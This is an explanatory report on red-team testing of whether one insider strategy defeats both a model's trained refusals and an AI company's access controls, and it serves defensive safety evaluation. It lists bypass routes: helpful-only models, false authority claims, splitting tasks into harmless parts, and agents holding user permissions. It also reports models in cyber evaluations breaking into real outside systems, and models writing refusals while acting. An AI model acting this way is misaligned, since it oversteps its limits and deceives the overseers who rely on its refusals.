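# Testing model refusals and access controls together: measuring how often one insider strategy defeats both

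## Why the two safeguards have to be tested together

In a joint test of refusals and access controls, testers play dishonest employees of an AI company and try to get a forbidden task done with the company's own models. Observers count how often each safeguard fails and how often both do. The first safeguard is the model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, and the second is the company's rules on who may use which model, on which data and with whose approval. Separate tests can show how often each safeguard fails, but not whether the same plan tends to beat both, and the value of having two safeguards depends heavily on that.

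### Refusals, access controls and insiders

A *trained refusal* is a model's learned tendency to decline a harmful or forbidden request. Training makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a model that declines a request may comply when the request is reworded.

An *access control* is a rule about which people or agents (AI systems acting on someone's behalf) may use a model, data or system. People or software outside the model enforce it. Required approvals count, such as a rule that two named people must sign off before anyone copies a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses the term only for permissions over data, and calls the rules on an AI system's inferences, tools and actions "action control". The wider sense suits a joint test better because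 someone attempting a forbidden task may run into both kinds of rule.

An *insider* is anyone with legitimate access to a developer's systems, from a junior engineer to the chief executive. Some insiders can also use a *helpful-only model*, a version without the usual refusals that the developer keeps for research and testing and the public cannot access. Developers routinely use less guarded versions in their work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company ran Claude models in cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards of its released models, and calls this standard for such tests. (A model without cyber safeguards is not necessarily helpful-only.) In four incidents, those models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly sealed test to the open internet.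 These were accidents, not insider attacks, but they happened because one protection failed by mistake while another was off by design.

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its failures before an adversary does. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A developer with two safeguards will want to claim credit for both in its safety case, and joint testing shows how much credit it may claim.

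### Why a developer would want both

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the gravest form of the insider threat in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their subject is a seizure of state power by a very small group, perhaps one person, using AI. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might balk, and AI systems that replace those people could remove the check. The authors name three risk factors:

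- AI workforces that are openly loyal to one leader
- AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while working for someone else
- exclusive access, for a few people, to the most powerful capabilities

Exclusive access is the factor that depends most directly on a developer's own rules. The authors note that employees already use helpful-only models. A developer will probably narrow that access as models become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand an exemption, without monitoring, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and staff would find it hard to say no.

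Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose two remedies, one for each safeguard. The first is to write rules into the model spec (the document that describes how a developer wants its models to behave) and train models to follow them. The rules would require models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around the developer's security or insert a secret loyalty. The second is information security that holds even against senior executives. A developer might confine models without guardrails to an interface that logs and monitors every use, require permission from several parties, or avoid training such models at all.

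Refusals and access controls protect against different things. Refusals don't help once an insider is working with a version of the model that lacks them, and Forethought points out that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them further on new examples) in the course of research, which can also produce a version that acts against the spec. Access controls do little about a person who already has access and asks for something forbidden. Each safeguard also protects the other. Access controls keep the helpful-only version out of reach, and refusals deny an insider a capable assistant for breaking the access controls. This is a good reason to have both, but also a reason to suspect that if one fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

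A powerful enough leader could switch both safeguards off, and the authors concede that this is a real risk. They reply that some protections, such as terms that bind a government customer, are beyond any one leader's power to remove, and that others become harder to remove once they are well justified and reduce productivity very little. They also expect many would-be usurpers to be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. This last point matters most for testing, because if difficulty deters people, it is worth knowing how difficult the attack is, even if a determined chief executive might still succeed.

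The same authors come close to proposing a joint test. They recommend that a designated red team try to gain unauthorised access to guardrail-free models and to insert secret loyalties, in as realistic a setting as possible, with guardrails, security and audits all in place. The aim is to find out whether these measures are strong enough in combination. A joint test would also count how often one strategy defeats both safeguards.

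Their coup scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, but the case for guarding against insiders does not depend on AI that capable. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky private uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Events in the autumn of 2026 gave this argument some support.

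On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account. On about 30 September, OpenAI personnel found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The complaint alleges that the engineer, who had no authority to enter the room, had hidden it there. Prosecutors also allege that he had earlier used a workplace productivity tool to ask repeatedly about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a court filing according to which he used an AI tool meant for employees to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

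He is charged only with "using or endeavoring to use a device to intercept oral communications", not with stealing or misusing a model. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. In a motion for his release, his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in November, and by 3 December prosecutors were asking for it to be revoked, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

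If the allegations are true, one plan involved both using an internal AI tool and breaking an access rule. That would not mean both safeguards failed, because nobody would expect a model to refuse questions about meeting rooms and travel.

Reuters also reported, citing five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that staff had warned for years about how much any employee could see. Most of the company's code sat in one repository, so anybody with access to the code could read details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred snoopers, but AI agents can now search through that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and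 Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew a similar lesson from the bugging case and think AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. It is easy to miscalculate how much safety such controls would add to a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

### The multiplication argument

A *strategy* is an insider's general plan for getting a forbidden task done. A *campaign* is one run of one strategy by one tester on one assigned task. A safeguard's *single-layer failure rate* is the share of campaigns in which it fails, whether or not the other safeguard also fails. A *joint failure* is a campaign in which both fail.

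Suppose the trained refusal fails in 10% of campaigns and the access control also fails in 10%. Under *independence*, the joint failure rate equals the product of the two individual rates, 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so both fail in 1% of campaigns and the second safeguard cuts the risk tenfold. Any departure from that product is *dependence*, which is positive when the safeguards fail together more often than the product predicts. We can't tell from the two 10% rates alone which case holds.

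They do set limits. Write *r* for the refusal's failure rate, *a* for the access control's and *j* for the joint failure rate. Every joint failure is also a failure of the refusal, so *j* cannot exceed *r*, and by the same reasoning it cannot exceed *a*. That gives the upper limit. For the lower one, consider the share of campaigns in which at least one safeguard fails. Adding *r* and *a* counts each joint failure twice, so this share is *r* + *a* − *j*. No share can be greater than 1, which means that *j* is at least *r* + *a* − 1. Nor can *j* be negative. Together:

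max(0, *r* + *a* − 1) ≤ *j* ≤ min(*r*, *a*)

These are the Fréchet bounds. When both rates are 10%, the bounds are 0% and 10%. The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 hypothetical campaigns at each bound and under independence.

| Outcome | Never fail together | Independent | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Only the refusal fails | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Only the access control fails | 100 | 90 | 0 |
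| Neither fails | 800 | 810 | 900 |

A team that tests only refusals will find 100 failures in every column, and so will a team that tests only access controls. Running ten million more campaigns in the same way would estimate both 10% rates almost exactly, but the results would still fit all three columns and everything in between. The missing number is the share of campaigns getting past the refusal that also get past the access control. It is 0% in the left-hand column, 10% in the middle and 100% on the right. Measuring it requires testing the same campaigns against both safeguards.

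Separate tests do show that the joint failure rate is no higher than the lower of the two single-layer rates. If the developer improves its access controls until they fail in 2% of campaigns, joint failures cannot exceed 2%. This limit holds only if both rates describe the same mix of attacks. If one team measured refusals against hostile prompts from outsiders and another measured access controls against network intruders, the two rates do not limit the joint failure rate for insiders. When both safeguards are weak, the separate rates also set a lower limit. If the layers fail in 80% and 70% of campaigns, the joint failure rate must be between 50% and 70%, so the two layers together can stop at most half of the campaigns, however their failures overlap.

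A *common cause*, one condition or act that makes both safeguards fail, can raise the joint failure rate far above the product of the single-layer rates even if it is rarely present. Suppose each safeguard fails in 10% of campaigns overall, and a common cause is present in 5% of campaigns. If the safeguards fail independently in the other 95%, each must fail in about 5.3% of those. Both safeguards then fail in 5% of all campaigns from the common cause and in about 0.3% by coincidence, for a total of about 5.3%. That is more than five times the 1% product, although each safeguard still has a 10% failure rate when tested separately.

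### Do AI safeguards share their failures?

Multiplying the failure rates of AI safeguards would be harmless if the safeguards tended to fail for unrelated reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether they do. They start from defence in depth, the engineering practice of stacking several protections so that safety survives the failure of some. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that they all fail together is 0.0000000001 if their failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

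Dung and Mai judged which of seven AI safety techniques were vulnerable to each of seven general conditions that might make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends during training to share its developers' goals. Three of the techniques that are easiest to adopt had almost the same weaknesses. These were training on human ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. The last two were vulnerable to the same six conditions, and training on human ratings was vulnerable to five of those six. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a shared pipeline and a shared assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

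Other pairs did better. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which directly alters a model's internal activity, cover most of each other's weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised from its safety training in dangerous ways.

This evidence comes from reasoning, not measurement. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and a shared failure condition shows only that two techniques could fail together, not how often they do. They also considered only training and design, so they left out access controls. Still, their result is relevant to refusals, which developers commonly produce by training on human or AI ratings. A developer that combines several kinds of refusal training should expect little of the benefit suggested by multiplying their failure rates. An access control does not depend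 on the training pipeline, which is some reason to hope that its failures are less closely tied to the model's. Tests need to check whether this holds against a person who can influence both the model and the permissions.

Positive dependence reduces the value of a second layer, but eliminates it only if every campaign that beats the first layer also beats the second. If the refusal fails in 10% of campaigns, and 40% of those also beat the access control, both safeguards fail in 4% of campaigns. That is four times what independence predicts, but the access control still stops 60% of the campaigns that beat the refusal.

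Dependence can, however, change which second layer is worth having. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique that fails in different ways from the others, even if it fails more often. The same holds for a developer choosing between two access controls to put behind that refusal. The first control fails in 10% of all campaigns, but in half of the 10% that beat the refusal, so both safeguards fail in 5% of campaigns. The second fails in 20% of campaigns, independently of the refusal, so both safeguards fail in only 2%. A developer that compared the controls by their separate test scores would pick the first, even though it leaves more campaigns that defeat both safeguards.

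## Listing the ways one strategy could defeat both

Before testing begins, the team lists every common cause it can think of that could make both safeguards fail, who could use each one, and which record would show its use. Without this list, testers learn only about the plans that happen to occur to them, and when both safeguards fail in a campaign, they may find that nobody kept the log that would explain why. Writing the list first also makes it harder to invent a cause afterwards to fit the failures.

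### Root causes and coupling factors

Nuclear engineers have made lists of this kind for decades, because one fault could stop both of a reactor's backup pumps. NUREG/CR-5485, a 1998 guide to modelling such failures, distinguishes the *root cause*, which is the basic reason a component failed, from the *coupling factor*, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause at once. Suppose a maintenance manual gives the wrong setting for a valve, and one technician follows it while servicing both pumps. The error in the manual is the root cause, and the shared manual and technician are coupling factors. Correcting the manual would prevent both failures, whereas using a different manual for each pump may still let one fail but would keep the other running.

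The guide's coupling factors include shared design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environment. Several have counterparts in an AI company. Two safeguards share an installation if one configuration file sets both, and they share maintenance if one team updates both. They share an environment if the same request, containing the same false statement, reaches both the model and the person who approves access. The closest equivalent to shared hardware is a developer using one model both to do the work and to screen access requests.

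Other parts of the method need adjusting. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses the guide's definition of a common cause component group: components, usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, that have a high potential to fail together. A trained refusal, which is a tendency in a model's weights, lacks these similarities to an access control, which is a rule that software or colleagues enforce. A team can't find the couplings by looking for similarities, so it has to trace what each safeguard depends on.

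Most root causes in a reactor are accidents or wear, which engineers can correct, but an insider chooses the root cause and can choose another when the first stops working. The coupling factor is therefore more useful to analyze here than the root cause. A developer can't rule out dishonest staff, but it can find where one dishonest act affects two safeguards.

The team can start by making two columns. The first lists everything that affects whether the model refuses: its weights and training data, the version that answers, its standing instructions and what the user tells it. The second lists everything that affects whether the access control works: accounts, group memberships, approvers, the requests they read and the code that enforces their decisions. Any entry that appears in both columns is a possible common cause of failure, as is any person who can change something in each.

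A candidate is only a hypothesis, and NRC staff have worried that uncertainties in nuclear modelling could sometimes lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures. Nuclear analysts then estimate numbers for each group, such as the beta factor (the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with others), but these estimates require data.

### Permissions that come with a weaker model

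The most direct way one strategy could defeat both safeguards is through a permission that also gives its holder a helpful-only model. An insider who obtains it, honestly or not, has got past the access control and no longer faces refusals. To detect this, the team needs records of who held which permission at the time and which version of the model answered each request, which developers may keep in different places. Transcripts alone are not enough, because a helpful-only model and an ordinary model that someone has persuaded to comply can give the same answer.

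Retraining a model is another, slower way for an insider with permission to do so to remove its refusals. Forethought also asks for information security that stops insiders from tampering with training. Access controls on training protect the refusals, so if the controls fail, the refusals can fail too. The list should record the direction of this dependence, because someone who breaks into the training system may be able to remove refusals, but someone who persuades a model to comply doesn't usually gain new permissions. Training logs and a comparison of the model's refusals before and after each training run would reveal this route.

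In 2025, outsiders could mostly only guess how often developers ran models with safeguards missing. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, that a system deployed inside a company might have different safeguards and permissions from its public version. They thought it plausible that companies used such systems with incomplete guardrails, but knew of no public evidence either way.

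Much of the evidence since then comes from accidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced refusals for cyber requests and without the production classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous activity and block it. OpenAI had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability.

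In Anthropic's own accidents, only the classifiers and monitoring were off, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models kept their safety training and were not the helpful-only versions that the company says it "sometimes" uses in testing. "Safeguards off" might mean that a model has lost its refusals, its classifiers, its monitoring or some combination, and only the loss of refusals defeats the trained refusal directly. A team making the list should therefore write down exactly what each internal version lacks.

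Neither company said in its July account how many employees could use these versions. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a broader complaint from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, that models inside the labs have not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name one. Outside scrutiny of internal use has begun. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it examines misaligned AI agents (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) rather than dishonest staff.

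In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic says it is still building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard. If employees can do this by accident, they can presumably do it on purpose. The stakes may also be higher inside a company than outside it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes an Anthropic model, somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5, that only its own staff will use.

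Developers may not need permanent helpful-only models. In a forum discussion of Forethought's coup report, one participant thought that labs could plausibly train very useful internal models that still had some limits, fine-tune special versions for particular evaluations, and delete the weights afterwards. A team listing the ways one strategy could defeat both safeguards should therefore record an owner, a purpose and an end date for each helpful-only version, because anyone who can reach a version that is no longer needed can still use it to get around both.

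### A false claim that both accept

An insider may say that a senior person has approved a task, or that it is part of an authorised test. The model has no reliable way to check, and a busy approver may not try. If both accept the claim, one lie defeats both safeguards, because both relied on the same unverified statement. The safeguards are even less independent if the approver reads the model's summary of the request, because the approver is then relying on the model for information while being meant to back it up.

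Anthropic's accidents show how one false statement can mislead both a model and its supervisors, although no insider lied in them. The prompt described Claude's test environment as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and its evaluation partner also believed this, because of a misunderstanding between them, and neither verified it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems or worked towards doing so.

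The models responded differently to the false statement. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. These three cases are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a shared false premise makes a joint failure possible without guaranteeing it. Tests should therefore record separately whether each safeguard was exposed to the false claim and whether it accepted it.

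To find this cause, investigators need the exact wording of both the insider's prompts to the model and the request for access, along with a record of what the approver checked. If the log records only "approved", they can't tell whether the approver telephoned the named executive or took the insider's word for it.

### Harmless-looking parts

An insider can also, without lying, divide a forbidden task into parts that each look acceptable. The model answers several ordinary questions, and approvers grant several ordinary permissions, perhaps weeks apart. The coupling factor is that both safeguards evaluate each request separately, so neither has the information that would reveal the plan.

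The software package in Anthropic's accidents shows how innocent such steps can look. To publish it, Claude needed an account on a public software registry. The account required an email address, and Claude first looked for a phone number so that it could get one. Many developers do each of these things for good reasons. One agent carried out the whole sequence, so a reviewer who read the full transcript could have followed it. An insider who spread the steps over several conversations or colleagues would leave no single transcript of the whole sequence.

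Reviewing a sample of records is particularly weak against an insider who splits a task across several transcripts. Anthropic says that for evaluations it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. If a reviewer reads a random 10% of transcripts and an insider has spread a task over five, the reviewer has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of reading at least one part, but only a one in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of reading all five. A reviewer who sees one part will probably find nothing wrong with it. A timeline that joins model requests and access requests by person and by project would reveal the plan, but many companies would have to build one for the exercise.

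### Agents that carry their users' permissions

An agent that works under its user's account can open whatever the user can open. The access control allows this because the account is authorized, which leaves the model's refusal as the only barrier to misuse of those permissions. Employees could always misuse their access by hand, but an agent lets them do so faster and more widely.

Refusals and access controls are more closely linked if the agent also helps administer permissions, for instance by sorting requests or changing group memberships. A model that agrees to an improper request may then grant the access in the same step. Both defences then depend on the same judgement, even if the company's security diagram shows them as separate. A separate human approval makes them partly independent again, provided the approver looks at more than the agent's recommendation.

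Anthropic says its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access, and that it has since reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. Its August 2026 risk report also disclosed, according to thezvi, a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The case shows that an agent can have valuable access without restrictions or oversight, a combination an insider would want, though it is not evidence that an insider used these agents.

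Logs often list an agent's actions under the employee whose account it used, so an investigator can't tell whether the employee opened a file, asked an agent to open it, or knew nothing about it. To distinguish these cases, the team needs to give the agent its own identity in the logs and link every permission change to the instruction that led to it.

### One person or team in charge of both

Some people can alter both safeguards as part of their jobs. A platform team might manage the configuration that selects which model answers and maintain the software that enforces permissions. A manager might have authority over the people who do each task. The coupling factor is shared control, which can remain even when the safeguards share no code or data.

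A mistake at Anthropic shows that one setting can disable two safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that disabled the classifiers against biological weapons on the company's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The flag also switched off logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges without those classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many lacked the screening to stop even the threat actors that Anthropic labels CB-1. A news item on Webull reports that the company fixed a gap in its biological safeguards and found no evidence of misuse, but worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

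A classifier judges content, not identity, so it is neither a trained refusal nor an access control, and this was not a joint failure of the two. But the loss of logging matters for testing them, because a finding of no misuse is less reassuring when the setting that removed the protection also removed records of what people did. Tests of each common cause should therefore use logs from a system that the cause can't switch off.

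Executives belong on the list for the same reason as administrators, even though they may never edit a configuration file. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. An executive with such a power can overrule advice about the model and may also be able to order an exemption from the access rules. An organisation chart won't reliably show who can do both. Change histories for both safeguards are more useful, provided they record who requested each change as well as who entered it.

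### Links that make the safeguards stronger

The list should also include ways the safeguards can help each other. For example, every refusal might alert a reviewer, who then freezes the insider's access. Whether this makes joint failures rarer depends on when the alert goes off.

If each safeguard independently fails in 10% of 1,000 campaigns, both fail in 10. If each insider asks the model only once, the alert goes off in the 900 campaigns in which the model refused. A perfect reviewer would prevent the 90 access-control failures among them. All 10 joint failures would remain, because the model never refused in those campaigns and so no alert went off. Measured dependence would rise, because the access control would now fail in only 1% of campaigns. The product of the two failure rates would be 0.1%, and the joint failure rate of 1% would be ten times that.

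The alert reduces joint failures if insiders need several attempts. Suppose the model refused at least once in 60 of the 100 campaigns that eventually beat the refusal. If the reviewer freezes access after each refusal, only the other 40 can end in joint failure, and at a 10% rate about 4 will.

An alarm triggered by the model's actions rather than its refusals responds to the right campaigns from the start. After its accidents, Anthropic introduced a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A similar alarm for insider misuse would tighten the outer safeguard when the model's own restraint had failed, and could push the joint failure rate below the product of the two separate failure rates.

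These measures don't work if people ignore the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its agents, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Gioino puts more of the blame on the tools, saying the company's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Both accounts could be true if the monitoring caught only some of the activity. Anthropic has had a similar problem, with human reviewers dismissing some valid warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. The team should therefore log when each alert arrived, who read it and what that person did next.

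### An example list

A list for a real company would name particular systems and job titles. The rows below describe only general classes, and the tests use harmless stand-ins for forbidden tasks on isolated copies of the systems. If the team believes nobody can exploit a certain cause, it should keep the row and check that belief against the permission records.

| Common cause | Effect on the two safeguards | Roles able to use it | Planned test |
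|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that includes a helpful-only model | The access control admits the user, and the model behind it does not refuse | Safety testers, some researchers | Assign the same tasks to testers with and without the permission, and log which version answers |
| Right to retrain | Access to training lets the user weaken refusals | Research engineers | Propose an improper training change, and record whether review stops it |
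| False claim of authority | The model and the approver both rely on the claim | Anyone who can request access | Present one false claim to both, and record what each accepts and checks |
| Divided task | Each safeguard judges one part at a time | Staff who work across projects | Spread one task over several requests, and see whether anyone connects them |
| Agent that helps administer permissions | One compliant answer also grants access | Anyone who can instruct the agent | Ask for access that the tester's role does not allow |
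| Control over both configurations | One person can weaken the refusal and the access rule | Platform administrators, executives | Have one tester request both changes, and see whether anyone independent must approve |
| Refusal that alerts a reviewer (protective) | A refusal leads to tighter access | Reviewers can strengthen or ignore it | Compare campaigns with alerts on and off, and time the reviewer's response |

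## Deciding what to measure and what counts as a failure

Before testing starts, the team must decide which rate to estimate and how scorers will tell from a campaign's records whether each safeguard failed. Either choice can change the result even if the safeguards stay the same.

### Three rates that sound alike

People who say that two safeguards "fail together" may mean any of three things. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separated them in a study of stacked defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse). Applied to refusals and access controls, they are:

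- *Task overlap*: the share of forbidden tasks on which testers can beat each safeguard when they attack the two separately. One team seeks the model's help and another seeks the necessary access, each using whatever works best on its own target.
- *Joint failure rate*: the share of campaigns in which the same strategy beats both safeguards.
- *End-to-end success rate*: the share of campaigns that complete the forbidden task against both safeguards as they normally operate, with the insider free to adapt.

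Suppose three companies each test ten tasks with two strategies, for 20 campaigns per company. In one strategy, the tester rewords the request until it looks harmless. In the other, the tester falsely claims that an executive has approved it.

At company A, the model helps with every reworded request but refuses anyone who claims special authority. The approvers ignore the wording but believe the claim. Testers can therefore beat each safeguard on all ten tasks, but neither strategy beats both. An insider who is free to mix strategies can complete all ten tasks by rewording the request to the model and claiming special authority to the approvers.

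Company B has the same model and approvers, but its software attaches the insider's conversation with the model to each access request. The approvers notice that the story in the conversation conflicts with the one in the request, so the mixed strategy fails. The task overlap is still ten out of ten, because a team testing the access control alone has no conversation to attach.

At company C, approvers phone the executive, and a team testing only the access control never gets past them. But the company's AI agent can also change permissions, and a reworded request gets the agent to both do the task and grant the access.

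| Company | Tasks on which separate attacks beat each safeguard | Joint failures | Tasks an adaptive insider completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

A and B have the same task overlap and joint failure rate but opposite end-to-end results. A and C have the same end-to-end result but differ on everything else. Alotaibi and Ahmed give similar reasons when discussing jailbreak defences: attackers tailor their prompts to each defence, and one defence can alter the input that the next one receives. The quantities are easy to mix up. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that an earlier version of their work measured the first while describing defences that "fail on the same inputs".

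A team measuring dependence needs the joint failure rate. The end-to-end success rate is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is how often an insider would succeed. Task overlap is still useful as a first look, since the separate attacks show whether each safeguard stops anything. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing safeguards both independently and in a realistic deployment, because a strong safeguard can hide a weakness in another.

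### Why the campaign is the unit

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured joint failure by giving every defence the same prompts. That doesn't work here, because the model receives a conversation while the access control receives a structured request. In a draft standard from the OpenID Foundation (2025), an access request consists of a subject, an action and a resource, with optional context such as the time of day. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) describe nearly the same elements in a guide for US federal agencies. Clever wording has no effect on software that only checks whether an account belongs to a group. The two safeguards may also act days apart.

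An insider's prompts and access requests share the same plan and goal, so the unit of measurement has to be the campaign. Each campaign is one row in the data, however many prompts and access requests it contains. A safeguard fails in a campaign if any attempt gets past it.

The definition of a failure should include the limits on a campaign. If a model helps on 10% of attempts, independently each time, a tester who may try 20 times will get help at least once in 88% of campaigns. The team should therefore set the number of attempts and the time allowed in advance, and apply the same limits to every strategy it compares.

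Testers should also give the model the tools that a real insider's model would have. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' threshold for refusing changes when they work with tools, and that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. A refusal rate measured in a plain chat window may therefore not apply to an agent connected to the company's files.

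For access controls, scorers need to know what the tester could actually do. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) distinguishes the point where software decides on a request from the point where software enforces the decision. A log from the decision point may show a correct denial even though a fault at the enforcement point let the tester in.

The first safeguard to stop a campaign usually ends it, so the strategy never reaches the other. Scorers should then mark the other safeguard "untested". If they mark it "held", it will appear to hold whenever the first one does, and this scoring alone will make two independent safeguards look dependent.

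To avoid the gap, testers can continue after a refusal as if the model had helped, and try the same strategy on the access control in an isolated copy. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) did something similar with AI agents in *Mind the GAP*. They scored a forbidden action when the model attempted it, before their enforcement software blocked it. Campaigns continued after a refusal count towards the joint failure rate but not towards end-to-end success, because a real insider would have stopped at the first barrier.

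### What counts as a failed refusal

A refusal fails when any version of the model gives the insider material help with the assigned task, regardless of what else it writes. Help is material if it completes a step the task requires or makes that step much easier. Material help from a helpful-only model therefore counts as a failed refusal, even though there was no refusal to overcome. Scorers should record whether the refusal was missing, weakened by retraining or overcome by persuasion, because each needs a different remedy.

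The model's words alone are poor evidence of what it did. Cartagena and Teixeira describe a model that wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried and exported the protected clinical data. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested seven open-weight models and found that 33.6% of their tool calls for harmful requests came with a written refusal. (A tool call is a model's instruction to run a piece of software, here one that fetches a web page.) Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared matched versions of the same requests in plain chat and with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in plain chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

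Scoring only actions would be just as misleading. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B called the web tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful response to 67.2%, mostly by answering from its internal knowledge. Scorers therefore have to read the whole record. If the model refuses and then attempts the action anyway, the refusal has failed, even if the access control blocks the action. If the model refuses only after it has done the work, scorers should still count the help it gave.

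Gupta and colleagues counted an answer that complies after a disclaimer as compliance, and they did not count a tool call without any text as a refusal. A joint test can use both rules unchanged, but it needs another for when a model produces nothing because of a crash. Although the crash prevented the model from helping, it doesn't show whether the model would have refused, so the tester should repeat the attempt.

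Partial help is harder to score. Wang and colleagues say that red-teamers should decide in advance what counts as a breach and how to measure it, and that the measure typically won't be binary. Nawal and colleagues had another model rate each response from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful. For an insider's task, a list of the required steps is easier to apply than a general scale. Suppose a task has four steps that need a model's help, and the model completes two before it refuses. A lenient scorer would count this as a successful refusal because the insider couldn't finish, while a strict scorer would count it as a failure because the insider has half the work and may get the rest elsewhere.

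The same disagreement arises when an insider splits a task into harmless-looking parts. Under a lenient rule, a refusal failure counts only if the model helped with a request it should have declined even in isolation. A scorer using a strict rule adds up all the help the model gave during the campaign.

### What counts as a failed access control

An access control can work as designed and still not stop the insider misuse it was meant to prevent. *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of Yasmin, who is allowed to read medical records to treat patients. If she reads them to sell the information to insurers, she breaks the policy, but the computer has not malfunctioned. It can check which account is reading which record, but not why, or whether Yasmin is the person using her account.

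Bishop and colleagues distinguish four levels of policy: what the organisation would ideally allow, given who is acting and why; what a computer system can enforce; what administrators have configured; and what the running system actually permits. An insider threat exists wherever a lower level permits more than a higher one. Each of these gaps can occur in an AI company. A safety tester may use a helpful-only model to plan a theft, and no permission setting can distinguish that use from a real test. An employee who has changed teams may keep an old permission because nobody removed it. An engineer may exploit a software flaw to reach files that the configuration forbids.

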